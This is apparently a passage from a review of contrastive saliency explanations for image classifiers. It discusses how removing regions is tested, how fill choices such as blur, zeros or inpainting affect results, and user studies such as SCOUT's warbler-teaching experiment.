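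The method only searched for the region that mattered most to the target, so these failures don't show that it chose the wrong region for that purpose. They show that a region chosen to explain "why dog?" often doesn't explain "why dog rather than cat?". The strongest competitor in this test is also the class that loses most when the region is removed, rather than the class that CLIP came closest to choosing, so it may be a class that nobody would have asked about.

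Choosing a different region rarely helped. In 92% to 94% of the COCO failures and 69% to 73% of the VOC failures, none of the eight regions passed. Liu and colleagues also tried a rule that switched to a more specific region if this barely reduced the effect on the target. It fixed only 55 failures in total. In those cases, the average share of the region inside the target's box fell by 14 to 28 percentage points, so the region that better answered the pairwise question was often in a less plausible place. This measures overlap with an object rather than between matched parts, but it shows that a region's location is a poor substitute for testing its effect.

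### The trouble with damaged images

Covering a cardinal's crest with a black patch hides the crest but also adds hard edges to the image. The network was probably trained on few images like this, so the margin may change because of the edges and not because the crest is gone. A patch shaped like the crest may also preserve the crest's outline.

Wang and Wang acknowledge that a missing region isn't well defined for these networks, so they tried three fills. The choice of fill can matter a lot. On the flower photographs, they kept only the supporting regions from an ordinary map made by multiplying activations and gradients. This raised the top class's share from 0.715 to 0.778 when they blurred the rest, but lowered it to 0.700 when they filled the rest with zeros. The weighted map still did better with either fill. Elisha and colleagues found similar trends with blurring, noise and inpainting,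 which fills a gap with plausible texture. The ranking of methods therefore seems fairly robust to the choice of fill, although the size of an effect can change.

Liu and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the chosen patches instead of painting over them. This leaves no visible edge, but the model still classifies an incomplete image. The cell search exchanges cells between two birds, which at least replaces one real feature with another. However, it chooses exchanges by how much they raise the foil's probability, so the resulting change of class isn't an independent test of the regions.

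It helps to test removing the evidence for A and, separately, the evidence for B. On a photograph that the classifier calls A, general damage to the image tends to shrink A's lead, just as removing evidence for A would. General damage is much less likely to increase that lead, so a rise after removing the evidence for B is more convincing than a fall after removing the evidence for A. Removing random regions of the same size from the same bird would show how much of a fall comes from damage alone.

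### Do the explanations help people?

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier and still be useless to the person looking at it. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations were useful for teaching people to tell two bird species apart. According to Wang and Vasconcelos, learners classified photographs and, after each mistake, saw a pair of birds with matching boxes drawn on them. The true species was the fact and the learner's wrong answer was the foil. The learners then took a test without help. This training worked much better than telling people only whether they were right.

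Wang and Vasconcelos saw two problems with the study. The boxes left the rest of each photograph visible, so people could have learned from something outside them. The two species also differed in colour, which made them easy to tell apart even without a good explanation.

The experiment with SCOUT used the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which colour alone doesn't separate and which vary a lot within each species. Everything outside the marked regions was darkened, and learners were told to ignore the dark areas. Learners first took a test of 20 photographs with a "don't know" option, which all of them chose. They then studied 10 pairs of birds and answered 20 questions with only two options, so guessing would have got about 50% correct.

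| What learners saw during training | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| SCOUT's regions | 95% |
| Whole photographs | 77% |
| Random regions | 60% |

The comparison with whole photographs is the most useful because it shows that directing learners' attention to certain regions helped more than showing them everything. The gap of 18 percentage points is large, but the experiment covers only one pair of species. Wang and Vasconcelos's account also omits the number of learners. The score of someone who knows 77% of the answers would vary by about 9 points from one 20-question test to another, so the precision of these averages depends heavily on how many people took part.

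The experiment doesn't show that overlap caused the improvement. SCOUT's regions are probably more likely than random ones to show the same part in both photographs, but also to lie on the bird and to show parts that distinguish the species. Pairs of whole photographs have an almost perfect part IoU, since both contain nearly every part, yet people learned less from them.

In their 2023 user study, Wang and colleagues asked 100 engineering students to rate their confidence in the model on a five-point scale after seeing different maps. Ratings averaged 4.34 for the team's contrastive maps and 4.02 for Grad-CAM, and 92% of the students said that the contrastive explanation increased their confidence. But a plausible map can increase someone's confidence even if it's wrong. The students guessed which classes the model might choose before they saw the maps but not afterwards, so the study didn't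 test whether the maps helped them predict the model's behaviour.

None of these studies varied overlap alone. The comparison by Vandenhende and colleagues comes closest, because the matched search's advantage over the other methods grew on pairs where it had the higher Same-KP. However, they selected those pairs by that score, and the methods may have differed in other ways, such as how well each region distinguished the species. The link between consistent explanations and better learning is therefore untested. A test could show every learner the same region on the first bird and, on the second bird, either the same part or a different part that affects the margin equally.
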